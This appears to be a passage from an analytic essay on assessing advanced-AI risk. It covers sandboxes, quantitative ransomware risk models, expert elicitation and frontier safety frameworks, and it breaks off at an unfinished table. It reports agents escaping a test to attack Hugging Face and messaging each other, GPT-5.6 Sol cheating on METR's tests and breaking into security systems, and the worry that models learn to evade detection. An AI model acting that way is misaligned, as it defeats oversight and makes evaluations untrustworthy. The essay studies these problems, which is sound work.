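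Other controls around the model have the same advantage. Access control limits which files and accounts an agent can use. A sandbox, or closed computing environment, limits what the programs running inside it can reach. Uncrewed Systems Technology (2024) describes runtime assurance, an established method for safety-critical software in which a monitor constantly checks a system's behaviour and keeps it within bounds. On an uncrewed aircraft, for example, a simple program could take over whenever the main one flew too low, without needing to identify the cause.

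Engineers who rely on containment assume that the system inside will not find a way out. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing a large number of agents on computer-security tasks when they attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI (2026) gave its account in *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published its own investigation the same month, finding that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part and that agents which were supposed to be isolated had been exchanging messages. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test's scoring worked.

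Engineers can't estimate a sandbox's failure rate as they would a pump's when the system inside is good at finding faults. They also can't treat 1,200 agents as 1,200 independent risks if the agents can share what they find. Sandboxes are still worth having, and people can find and repair their faults, but monitoring also has to be fast. OpenAI traced the attack to its agents about a week after it ended, and by then Hugging Face had already made it public.

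### Do most AI risks need new methods?

Noriega and Casanovas, in *From the Pascal Wager to Value Engineering*, are more confident in conventional methods. They divide AI risk into three types, much as forecasters split share prices into a trend, sudden shocks and a remainder. "Inertial" risk grows as AI steadily spreads, and they recommend watching it. "Disruptive" risk comes from unexpected events, such as the boom that followed ChatGPT, and they recommend reacting quickly with methods from fields such as health and finance. "Fundamental" risk comes from the autonomy and adaptability of AI systems. They think conventional methods can be adapted to all three, but that fundamental risk needs "a more circumspect approach".

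In one of their examples, a pathologist lets an AI system screen tissue samples. The hospital has approved the procedure, the supplier guarantees that the system works, and insurance covers mistakes. If the system misses a tumour, these arrangements help settle who must compensate the patient.

This seems right for many uses of AI. Each screening error harms one patient, and the hospital can count errors and learn from them. It is less reassuring about catastrophes, because compensation requires someone who can still pay and someone who can still receive the money. The comparison with share prices doesn't help either, since they reflect what investors expect to earn, not the harm AI does. For fundamental risk, Noriega and Casanovas propose designing systems around explicit human values, so people can objectively assess how well a system avoids a given harm. That assessment would need a clear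 specification and a test that the system doesn't react to, and both are among the assumptions in doubt.

Two studies of an imaginary uncrewed combat aircraft support a similar division. The aircraft is controlled by artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most intellectual tasks. *It’s risk, Jim, but not as we know it* (Salmon, McLean and colleagues, 2022) uses a method called Work Domain Analysis–Broken Nodes. Analysts draw the system as a network that runs from its overall purposes, through the values people judge it by and the functions it performs, down to its equipment. They then "break" each item in turn and ask what would happen. If the broken item were a value such as protecting civilians, the plane might harm civilians in completing its mission.

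For the fuller study, Salmon, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *When tomorrow comes*, added a second method, Event Analysis of Systemic Teamwork–Broken Links. This one breaks the connections between people, tasks and information, as when an order to turn back never reaches the plane. The two methods produced five categories of risk:

- sub-optimal performance;
- goal alignment, where the system pursues its goals at the expense of other values;
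- super-intelligence, where people can no longer manage the system;
- over-control;
- enfeeblement, which usually means that people lose skills by relying on a machine.

Existing defence design processes could manage most of the performance risks. The analysts thought the rest needed new controls on developers, within the AGI and in the wider system around it. They also concluded that conventional safety management had never dealt with goal alignment or super-intelligence risks, which the 2022 study had already rated as more critical than poor performance.

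Salmon and colleagues found these hazards with methods that, like FMEA and STPA, work through a system piece by piece, so conventional analysis can at least help people list unconventional hazards. But the analysts had no real aircraft to check their list against. Others had been writing about both new categories for years, so the analysts may partly have found what they expected.

### Can anyone predict a more intelligent agent?

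Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, argues that part of the difficulty is permanent. His proof works by contradiction:

1. Define a superintelligence as a system smarter than any person, and suppose that some person can accurately predict its decisions.
2. That person could then make the same decisions.
3. The person would therefore be as smart as the system, which contradicts the definition.

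He connects this with Vinge's Principle, according to which a less intelligent agent cannot accurately predict all the decisions of a more intelligent one. For example, the developers of the chess computer Deep Blue knew that it would try to win but not which moves it would make.

Yampolskiy's step from predicting a system's decisions to being as smart as the system is doubtful. A weak chess player can run a copy of a chess program on a second computer, with the same settings, and learn each move before the first computer plays it. She predicts the program perfectly but is still a weak player. Yampolskiy could answer that the prediction comes from the copy rather than the player, and that running a copy of a dangerous system may itself be dangerous. His conclusion is also modest, because he rules out predicting every decision but accepts that people can do better than chance. He infers that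 AI can never be 100 per cent safe, but airliners are not 100 per cent safe either.

Yampolskiy himself quotes the reply that people can often predict an outcome without predicting the moves that lead to it. A beginner who plays Deep Blue can be sure she will lose. He also cites work by Israeli and Goldenfeld on computer simulations whose details nobody can work out without running them, although a simpler model predicts their large-scale behaviour. But the beginner can predict the result only because she knows Deep Blue's goal. Developers are much less sure what goal a trained model will pursue in a new situation.

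A safer way to bound the outcome is to limit what the system can affect. A chess program with no network connection cannot empty a bank account, however well it plays. Engineers can set such limits without predicting the system's moves, but they need a complete list of the ways it can affect the world, and a more intelligent system may find one that is missing from the list. Tighter limits also make the system less useful. Even a system that can only give advice can affect the world through the people who follow that advice.

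Yampolskiy also relies on Rice's theorem, which states that no single procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has a given non-trivial behaviour, such as producing a particular output. People can still prove something about one program, especially if they designed it to make the proof possible. Klein and colleagues (2009), in *seL4*, proved that the core of an operating system, about 8,700 lines of C code, does what its specification requires, assuming among other things that the hardware works. The proof took about 200,000 lines.

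So Rice's theorem doesn't rule out an AI system that people can prove safe in some stated respect. However, developers don't design today's models to make such proofs possible. If a model reads text in fragments from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible inputs of just 100 fragments, far too many to check one by one. No one has a formal specification of a harmless answer, either. For now, proofs are more practical for the software around the model, such as the sandbox and the code that grants permissions. Such a proof would have to hold whatever the model does, so nobody would need to predict the model's behavior.

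## Can the risks of advanced AI be quantified?

Nobody can yet prove that a leading AI model will do no serious harm, so a company deciding whether to release one has to judge how much harm is likely. Often the company's best evidence is the model's scores on tests of dangerous abilities.

### From a test score to a risk

A benchmark is a standard set of tasks for comparing AI models. A model that solves half of the puzzles in a computer-security benchmark could probably help a criminal, but its score doesn't measure how many criminals would use the model, how often they would attack, how well their targets defend themselves or what a successful attack would cost. Touzet and colleagues therefore treat a capability score as only an input to a risk estimate.

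The score and the risk can also change independently. If companies start installing security updates more promptly, the risk falls but the score stays the same. A model that improves only at puzzles that no real attack involves will score higher, with hardly any change in the risk. Benchmarks also usually test several abilities at once, so a higher score doesn't always show which ability has improved.

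To turn a capability score into a risk estimate, analysts need scenarios that trace how the ability could lead to harm, and estimates for each step. Touzet and colleagues complain that most published work on AI provides only one of the two. Analysts who make estimates without scenarios tend to measure whatever is easy to measure, while scenarios alone can't show whether a safeguard is worth its cost.

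### Probabilistic risk assessment for AI

A failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) needs a list of parts, which nobody has for a neural network. Wisakanto and colleagues instead start from "aspects" of the system, including what it can do, what it knows, what it has access to (its "affordances") and which areas of life it could affect.

For example, a bank might use an AI agent to answer customers' emails. The agent can write convincing messages, knows the bank's security procedures, and can send email from the bank's address. None of these is alarming alone, but an assessor who considers them together will notice that the agent could persuade customers to hand over their savings.

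The assessors then trace the causal pathway in both directions. Working forwards, they might suppose that a fraudster hides instructions in an email, the agent follows them, and some customers move their money to the fraudster's account. Working backwards from the lost savings, they ask what else could have caused the loss, such as the agent giving somebody the wrong account number.

Next, the assessors estimate the likelihood and severity of each pathway. Wisakanto and colleagues ask for broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, because there are no records to support exact figures. The bank's assessors might put the chance of the fraud at between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 a year, and the loss at between $1 million and $10 million. The expected loss is then between $1,000 and $100,000 a year. The two tenfold bands combine into a hundredfold range, but that is still narrow enough to rank this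 fraud below a risk with an expected loss of at least $1 million a year.

A workbook combines the estimates into a "report card", and the assessors also record the evidence and assumptions behind each estimate. For example, if they assumed that the agent can't see account balances and an update later gives it access, reviewers can find every estimate that depended on that assumption. This record may be the most useful part of the method, since it remains useful even if the first estimates were poor.

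The list of aspects helps people look for hazards in places they would otherwise skip, but it can't show that they have found them all. Wisakanto and colleagues accept this and recommend leaving an ample buffer for unknown risks, but nobody knows how large to make it. Analysts struggled to choose a margin even for rockets and reactors, which had an accident record to learn from.

### A ransomware model from start to finish

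Cyber attacks leave more records than most AI-related harms, and *Scalable Delphi* (2026) describes cyber risk as one of the most developed areas of quantitative AI risk modelling. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built nine models of different attacks. To calculate the expected harm per year, each model multiplies the number of attackers, the number of attacks each attempts, the chance that an attack succeeds, and the damage a successful attack does.

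One model covers criminal gangs of about ten people who break into companies with 75 to 250 employees, steal their files, encrypt their computers and demand a ransom. Murray and colleagues first estimate how much harm the gangs would do without any useful help from AI.

They start with about 700 individuals and groups who carry out ransomware attacks. They assume that 200 of these are ten-person gangs, that 40 per cent of the gangs target companies of this size, that 40 per cent of those both steal and encrypt files, and that 29 per cent of the gangs that do both get in through software flaws. That leaves about ten gangs. Some of these shares are shaky. For example, the reports they consulted disagree widely about how many attackers both steal and encrypt files, and they chose 40 per cent because it was the figure they could use most directly.

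They had three estimates of how many attempts each gang makes a year. The estimate was 150 based on the work a small team can handle, 350 based on past successes, and about 400 based on what a gang would need to get one ransom a month. They settled on 200.

A successful attack then requires nine steps. The middle column below shows the most likely chance of success at each step if the gang reaches it. The right-hand column shows the corresponding figure for a gang with the best AI of October 2025.

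| Step | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Get into the network | 60% | 66% |
| Run malicious programs | 50% | 61% |
| Gain an administrator's powers | 70% | 76% |
| Explore the network | 85% | No estimate sought |
| Spread to other machines | 65% | 70% |
| Gather valuable files | 90% | No estimate sought |
| Keep control from outside | 90% | No estimate sought |
| Copy the files out | 85% | No estimate sought |
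| Encrypt the computers | 80% | 82% |

Multiplying the middle column gives 6.4 per cent. Each success costs the victim about $0.8 million, mostly for recovery, since only about 30 per cent of victims pay the ransom. The total is

10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million = $102 million a year.

Murray and colleagues made two rough checks of the model. In it, each gang collects about $2.1 million a year in ransoms, leaving each member perhaps $150,000 after costs, which they consider plausible. If all ransomware criminals earned as much as these gang members, ransoms would total about $600 million a year. The research firm Chainalysis put the actual total for 2024 at $813 million. That is encouraging, but ransoms make up only a fifth of the harm in the model, and there is no similar check on the recovery costs.

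### Asking experts about AI

Almost no data connect a benchmark score to a criminal's success, so the right-hand column has to come from judgement. Murray and colleagues used two benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench, with 40 tasks each. They asked experts how each number in the model would change if a gang had an AI system able to solve a certain task and every easier one.

Murray and colleagues used a version of the Delphi method, in which experts make estimates separately, learn what the others think and then revise. For each number, an expert gives a lowest and a highest plausible value, then a best guess, then a level of confidence that the true value lies within that range. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), a companion paper, explains that this sequence is meant to reduce overconfidence. Of the 43 specialists approached, nine took part. One gave an estimate for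 AI-assisted attacks that was a third of the baseline, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability.

The nine experts worked on only one of the nine attack models, because a single model requires about 50 estimates from each person. To cover the rest, Murray and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model, play five security specialists with different backgrounds. The AI figures in the table come from these simulated experts.

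A computer then picks a value for each factor at random from an expert's range, multiplies the values, and repeats this 100,000 times. For the ransomware gangs with AI, the most likely total is $103 million a year, and 90 per cent of results lie between $8.8 million and $1.75 billion.

The $1 million gap between the baseline of $102 million and the simulation's most likely total of $103 million understates the effect of AI, because the two figures are different kinds of summary. The baseline is a product of most likely values. Multiplying the most likely values for AI-assisted gangs gives roughly $250 million. The simulation has a lower peak because one low factor is enough to make a product small, whereas a very high total requires several high factors together. Most results therefore cluster at the low end, with a long tail above them.

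The choice of experts matters even more. The simulated specialists gave probabilities close to those of the human experts, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of gangs were up to 70 per cent lower. When Murray and colleagues used each set of estimates to calculate total harm, the human experts' estimates produced a much larger increase, in some comparisons more than ten times as large.

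In the model of espionage by the most capable governments, AI even appeared to reduce the harm. Murray and colleagues think this happened partly because the simulated experts expected AI tools to hinder the spies, and partly because the experts gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline had, which lowered the average for reasons unrelated to espionage.

Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. They also leave out defenders' use of AI and any kind of attack that nobody has thought of.

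### How errors multiply

The top of the range for the ransomware gangs is about 200 times the bottom. Ranges this wide are hard to avoid when analysts multiply many uncertain numbers.

If a chain has six steps, each with an estimated probability of 0.2, the chance that all six happen is 0.2⁶, or 64 in a million. If each estimate could be wrong by a factor of 3 either way, the true probability of each step could be anywhere from about 0.07 to 0.6.

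If the errors are independent, some estimates will be too high and others too low, and they will partly cancel. Multiplying numbers means adding their logarithms, and when independent errors of equal size are added, their typical total grows with the square root of how many there are. The product is therefore uncertain by a factor of about

3^√6 ≈ 15.

If the errors all point the same way, nothing cancels, and the factor is

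3⁶ = 729.

In the first case, the chance that the whole chain occurs lies between about 4 in a million and 1 in 1,000. In the second, it could be anything from 1 in 11 million to 1 in 21.

There is good reason to expect errors in AI estimates to tend to point the same way, because an expert who overrates AI will probably overrate it at every step. The simulation by Murray and colleagues partly allows for this by taking all the values in each run from one expert, so a pessimist's numbers stay together, but it can't reveal a mistake that every expert makes.

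A different mistake, ignoring how gangs vary in skill, makes the answer too low. Suppose half of all gangs are skilled and succeed at each step 90 per cent of the time, and the other half succeed 10 per cent of the time. An analyst who uses the first-step average of 50 per cent for all six steps gets an overall chance of 1.6 per cent. But the skilled gangs complete all six steps 53 per cent of the time and the unskilled ones almost never do, so the true average is about 27 per cent, or 17 times as high. A gang that has passed the first few steps is almost certainly skilled. Murray and colleagues therefore ask experts for the chance of success at each step given that the previous one has succeeded, though an expert can easily forget the condition.

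### Losses that have not happened yet

All of this assumes that somebody has written down the chain of events. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell et al., 2025) is more concerned with the missing chains. It divides possible catastrophes into events that nobody has imagined, events that people have imagined but not seen, and events that have already happened. It aims to move as many as possible from the first group to the second by having one team write detailed disaster scenarios and another estimate how likely and costly each would be.

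Carpenter and colleagues take their example from terrorism insurance. American insurers have to estimate their losses from attacks that have never happened. One official scenario describes a car bomb that spreads radioactive material over Atlanta, and specifies the street corner, the hour and the wind direction. An insurer can look up which of its customers have buildings downwind and add up the damage. However, the official request covers only the cost of the attack, not its likelihood, so the precedent supports only the easier half of the proposal.

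Their mathematics starts from a standard insurance model called the compound Poisson process. Events arrive at random at a steady average rate, and each causes a loss of random size. If *N*(*t*) is the number of events in *t* years and *Zᵢ* is the loss from the *i*th, the total loss is

*X*(*t*) = *Z*₁ + *Z*₂ + … + *Z*_*N*(*t*).

If the size of each loss doesn't depend on how many events occur, the average total loss is the average number of events per year times the number of years times the average loss per event.

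Suppose an insurer covers a country's hospitals against failures of their AI systems. Small failures happen twice a year and cost $5 million each, for an average of $10 million a year. The insurer's scenario team then describes a fault in a widely used AI system that shuts down every hospital simultaneously. The underwriters, who price risks for insurers, estimate that this would happen once in 50 years and cost $2 billion, for an average of $40 million a year. The expected loss is then $50 million a year, four-fifths of it from an event that has never happened.

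An insurer who looked only at the past ten years of losses would probably underestimate the risk. If a national shutdown happens once every 50 years on average, the chance of going ten years without one is e^(−10/50), or 82 per cent. The records would then show an average loss of about $10 million a year, a fifth of the true figure. In the other 18 per cent of cases they would show a huge loss, and the insurer might overestimate the risk. These errors would balance out over many decades if the rates never changed, but people need the estimate before the first catastrophe, when one based on the records can only be too low. The rates for AI also change, because next year's systems will be able to do things that no system in the records could.

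Carpenter and colleagues use the term "Lucretius problem" for the habit of judging the future only by past experience. They expect their process to correct excessive fear as well as complacency, because a frightening story has less influence once someone has assigned it a low probability.

They also want the writers and the underwriters to stay independent. One reason to agree is that detail makes a story more convincing, even though every added detail makes it less likely. In the 1980s, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked some people how likely it was that a flood somewhere in North America would drown more than 1,000 people, and asked others about an earthquake in California causing such a flood. The second group gave higher probabilities, although the first event includes the second. A writer who has spent weeks on a scenario will find this effect hard to notice. Also,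 someone who has to price a scenario may avoid imagining anything that is hard to price.

The $50 million still leaves out any scenarios the team hasn't imagined. A method ecologists use to estimate how many animals they have failed to count could give a rough idea of how many are missing. If two teams each list 20 scenarios and 16 appear on both lists, the overlap suggests a total of about 20 × 20 / 16 = 25. The teams have found 24 between them, so only about one seems to be missing. But this works only if the teams think independently, and the 27 students who wrote the same program separately often made the same mistakes. If both teams have read the same books, their lists will overlap heavily even if they have missed many scenarios.

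### Do the experts' estimates hold up?

Researchers can test some of the inputs directly. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether AI helps beginners do dangerous kinds of laboratory work. Models had been outscoring experts on written biology tests, raising fears that they could help an amateur make a virus.

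Researchers recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience and gave them all access to the internet. Half also got the leading AI models of mid-2025, without some of the usual safety filters. For eight weeks, both groups worked on tasks that imitated the main stages of producing a virus, using a harmless one. Nobody taught them how to do the tasks, and the staff who assessed the results didn't know who had used AI.

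Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). So few people succeeded that this comparison is weak evidence about whether AI helped. If AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting the effect.

In a later analysis, Hong and colleagues therefore pooled the evidence from all the tasks. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This is consistent with no effect or a modest hindrance, but it makes a fivefold increase very unlikely. People with AI also tended to get further through the procedures, even when they didn't finish. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

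These results apply to beginners who worked with mid-2025 models after four hours of training in how to use them. The trial did not cover obtaining materials or setting up a laboratory. Newer models may help more, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case.

The trial also tested forecasts made before its results came out. Subject-matter experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting contests) predicted success rates of 12 per cent without AI and 27 per cent with it. At those rates, the AI group would have had about 21 successes and the other group nine. They had four and five, so the forecast for the group without AI was less clearly wrong. The forecasts also implied that AI would multiply the success rate by 2.25, which is within the interval from the pooled analysis. The trial therefore gives more reason to doubt the predicted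 success rates than the ratio between them.

Forecasts of what AI can do, by contrast, have tended to be too low. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, asked AI specialists and superforecasters how likely AI was to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The specialists gave about 9 per cent and the superforecasters about 2 per cent. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025. In a later survey by the institute, most experts predicted that AI would not match a team of top virologists on a difficult written test until after 2030, but a model had apparently already done so.

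A few questions can't show how good forecasters are in general, and events with a 2 per cent chance do sometimes happen. Still, experts seem to have underestimated how fast test scores would rise and overestimated what beginners would achieve with the AI models' help. A risk model needs both judgements, the first to predict the next AI model's ability and the second to estimate how much harm that ability could cause. The first error lowers the risk estimate and the second raises it, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel out.

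### Are rough numbers better than none?

Critics say these estimates are falsely precise. A figure such as $103 million looks like a measurement, and people who repeat it will usually leave out the range from $8.8 million to $1.75 billion. An interested party can also make small adjustments at many points in a long calculation. If a developer lowers each of ten factors by 20 per cent, the total falls by almost 90 per cent, yet each change may be easy to defend, and an outsider who saw only the total wouldn't notice them.

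Supporters reply that companies already judge risk when they release a model, and that writing the judgement down lets other people criticise it. Murray and colleagues hope that experts who see the numbers can find exactly where they disagree. In their own study, the human and simulated experts agreed quite well about the chance of success at each step of an attack and disagreed mainly about quantities, such as the number of gangs and the damage from each attack. Verbal ratings such as "moderate" would not have revealed this. Murray and colleagues also object to relying on capability thresholds alone, because a company that never measures risk can't tell how much its safeguards reduce it.

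I think the supporters are right when a decision stays the same across the whole range. Suppose a safeguard would halve the harm from the ransomware gangs. It would save $4.4 million a year at the bottom of the range and $875 million at the top. If it costs $2 million a year, it is worth buying wherever in the range the truth lies. If it costs $50 million, the decision depends on where the truth lies, so more research could settle it. If it costs $1 billion, it isn't worth buying on the simulated experts' estimates, but it might be on the human experts' much higher ones, and the people deciding would need to look into that disagreement before relying on either group.

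Broad ranges partly answer the complaint about precision, because nobody will mistake "between $10 million and $1 billion" for a measurement, but they don't correct for harms the estimate leaves out. Murray and colleagues measure all harm in dollars for simplicity, so deaths at a hospital under attack would count only through their financial cost. A scenario that nobody has written down adds nothing to the total, just as if it had been proven harmless.

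For the worst risks, the range may be too wide to guide decisions. A government might accept a 1 in 11 million chance of an engineered pandemic and would certainly refuse a 1 in 21 chance, but it can't determine which of the two it faces from a six-step estimate whose errors all go in the same direction. Ransomware modellers can correct their forecasts every year using new payment figures, whereas pandemic analysts have to test the steps separately, as Hong and colleagues did, and each trial takes months while the AI models keep changing.

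## Do adaptive safety plans work for advanced AI?

The companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, mostly rely on safety frameworks with capability thresholds. The structure of these frameworks is much like that of the Thames plan:

| Part of the plan | Thames Estuary | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Signpost | Measurements of sea level | Tests of dangerous abilities |
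| Trigger | A rise that still leaves time to build | A capability threshold |
| Action | Raise the walls or replace the barrier | Add stronger safeguards, or halt |

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes what the frameworks share. Companies set out when they will test a model, for example during training, before release and after release. They intend to test it in ways that bring out its full abilities, to halt development if a worrying ability appears before the safeguards are ready, and to update the framework periodically.

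An adaptive safety plan can replace long-range prediction only if people can read the signposts, get the warning early enough, have agreed what to do, and can recover from any harm that happens in the meantime.

### What do the thresholds require?

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds, High and Critical. If a model reaches High, OpenAI does not release it until the company has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI also has to have safeguards in place during development, whether or not it plans a release. An internal group of senior staff recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

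For cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can, without human guidance, find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and write working attacks that exploit them. It is also Critical if, given only a general goal, it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets without human guidance.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has thresholds for four kinds of AI system. According to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), they are systems that could:

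- significantly help people with, say, an undergraduate science degree to make and use chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage;
- replace the rare specialists whom a well-funded team would need to develop new weapons of this kind, with effects at least as bad as those of COVID-19;
- plausibly carry out sabotage that irreversibly raises the odds of a later global catastrophe, because people rely on them heavily and give them access to sensitive systems;
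- automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams, above all in AI itself.

The last threshold has the most exact definition. A model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost would pass it. Anthropic would also count the threshold as passed if AI progress doubled in speed and automated research was a plausible cause. In its example, normal progress is a ninefold gain in a year, so doubled progress would be an 81-fold gain, or two years' worth in one. But people can measure a doubled rate only after it has continued for a while, and by then the models are already well ahead of the old trend. Anthropic partly allows for this by also counting a doubling that it expects but has not yet observed.

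### Can anyone read the signposts?

METR's time horizon is one of the best-known measures of what AI models can do. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* explains that METR gives a model more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day. METR defines a task's length as the time a person would need for it, and estimates the length of task that the model can complete half of the time.

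In June 2026 METR (2026) tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model hid code in its trial submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted source code that gave away the expected answer. The result depends heavily on how METR scores these attempts:

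| How METR scores cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| It discards the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | None given |

METR does not consider any of these numbers robust. Its tasks had worked better for earlier models. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an older OpenAI model, METR estimated 162 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes. The top of that range is less than five times the bottom. For Sol, the top is eight times the bottom under the usual rule and almost 900 times the bottom if METR discards the cheating.

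METR still concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research, and that it had not reached OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement. METR based these conclusions on other test scores, which OpenAI supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI abilities. Both are reasonable evidence, but people watch a signpost partly to find out when a trend has broken, and they can't learn that from a reading that assumes the trend has continued.

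METR had also signed a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI reviewed the report before publication. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result. But it acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions based on private information, and it advises the public not to rely on the evaluation as formal oversight.

Tests of a model's behaviour are also difficult to interpret because less misbehaviour may not mean a safer model. METR found it somewhat reassuring that Sol misbehaved so openly, because OpenAI's monitoring had caught the misbehaviour and OpenAI had reported it. METR wrote that it might worry more if later models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection.

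OpenAI's next major model, GPT-6 Astra, misbehaved much less in tests. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI built a test in which a model faces very hard hacking tasks and could cheat by breaking into the surrounding security systems instead. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), Sol, running without its production safeguards, tried this in 56 per cent of tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI takes this as a sign that Astra is better behaved. It may be, but a model that recognised the trap would have produced the same result. METR thinks outsiders can't settle such questions with ordinary pre-release tests and would need deep access to a company's internal systems.

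Biology tests have become ambiguous in a simpler way. In its announcement of the policy's third version, Anthropic (2026) says that its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge. It can therefore no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing the tests doesn't show that the risk is high either. Anthropic also supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time the trial ended.

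### How early does the warning come?

A slow trial matters more when models improve quickly. In January 2026 METR estimated that the time horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every seven months since 2019. In May the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, put the doubling time at 4.2 months for tasks that models complete 80 per cent of the time.

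The formula for the mussels in the reservoir, 2^(*L*/*D*), gives the growth in the time horizon while people are still preparing their response:

| Time needed to respond | Doubling every 7 months | Every 4.2 months | Every 89 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 weeks | × 1.1 | × 1.3 | × 1.4 |
| 6 months | × 1.8 | × 2.7 | × 4.1 |
| 2 years | × 11 | × 52 | × 295 |

A company that can respond within weeks can keep up with this trend. But a legislature that takes two years to pass a law will be regulating very different models from the ones it first discussed, if the trend lasts that long.

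The European Union's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) addresses such gaps by requiring companies that sign it to include a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must account for the possibility that the model may improve after the assessment, that the tests may have missed some of its abilities, and that people may get around the safeguards. Each company chooses a suitable margin. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company's practices fit the code and California's law on frontier AI.

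The growth formula can help a company set the size of the margin. Suppose a company believes that a model would become dangerous once it could do 40 hours of skilled work alone, and that the safeguards take six months to build. If the horizon doubles every 4.2 months, the company has to start building when the model's horizon reaches about 15 hours. If its tests might detect only half of the true horizon, it has to start when the measured horizon reaches 7 hours. Using its usual scoring, METR estimated Sol's horizon at 11.3 hours, with a range from 5 to 40, so this company could not tell whether Sol had passed either trigger.

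The differences between the three ways of scoring Sol also amount to more time than most of these delays. At the UK institute's rate, going from 11.3 hours to 71 hours takes about 2.7 doublings, or 11 months, and going from 11.3 hours to 270 hours takes about 19 months.

However, risk does not necessarily double when task length does. If an attack takes 40 hours of skilled work, a model that improves from 10-hour tasks to 20-hour ones may add little danger, while one that improves from 20 to 40 may add a great deal. The table therefore shows how quickly a test result goes out of date, not how quickly the danger grows.

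### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic promised stricter sets of safeguards for models above given thresholds. It defined the first sets in detail and left the later ones largely blank, hoping to fill them in as it learned more. In May 2025 it put the stricter safeguards against chemical and biological weapons into effect, including programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers. Anthropic says it took this precaution whenever it was unsure whether a model had passed a threshold.

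In February 2026, with version 3.0, Anthropic dropped its pledge to hold models back until it had adequate safeguards. It gave three main reasons:

1. The thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected, so it couldn't use them to persuade other companies and governments that the danger had arrived.
2. Governments had acted slowly, and American politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth.
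3. Some of the safeguards for more capable models might be impossible for one company to provide. Anthropic cites a RAND report which found that protecting a model's weights against the most capable states is "currently not possible" and will probably need help from national security agencies.

The policy now has one list of things Anthropic plans to do whatever its competitors do, and a more demanding list that it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic has made some commitments to follow the second list if it is confident that the other relevant developers are doing the same. It argues that if one developer paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead",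 as PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* reports. Anthropic admitted that the situation it feared had not yet arisen, but considered it likely enough to prepare for.

According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders who follow the company closely think that it broke its commitments, and some now regard all such promises by AI companies as worthless. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Anthropic employee's personal defence of the change, replies that the company could always revise the policy and had said that it might drop key commitments if competitors did not make similar ones. It concedes that people could easily have got the impression of a binding promise. One commenter on the defence quotes an earlier description of such commitments, which said that a developer would delay its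 models "if needed", and thinks it would be odd if this had silently meant "unless others don't".

Changing a plan is not a fault in itself. The Environment Agency also revised its plan for the Thames, but it kept the required wall heights and brought some deadlines forward. Anthropic kept the idea of thresholds but weakened its promises about what it would do when a model crossed one. It also issued five versions of the policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026. If a company can rewrite a trigger this easily, outsiders can't count on the action that the trigger is meant to start.

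On the other hand, the old promise would have done little good if nobody could have kept it. Anthropic has replaced it with a report on the overall risk from its models every three to six months, reviewed by outsiders in some cases, and a list of safety goals with target dates. These goals aren't binding, but they produce some results. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) describes an automated system for finding "jailbreaks", which are prompts that get a model past its safeguards. The goal was for the system to match everything found by all participants in the company's public reward scheme, and Anthropic says it achieved this in October, almost three months early. Anthropic set the goal, built the system and judged the result, so outsiders have to trust it at each step.

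### OpenAI reaches its Critical level

OpenAI kept its thresholds, and in August 2026 it had to act on one. The main events were:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
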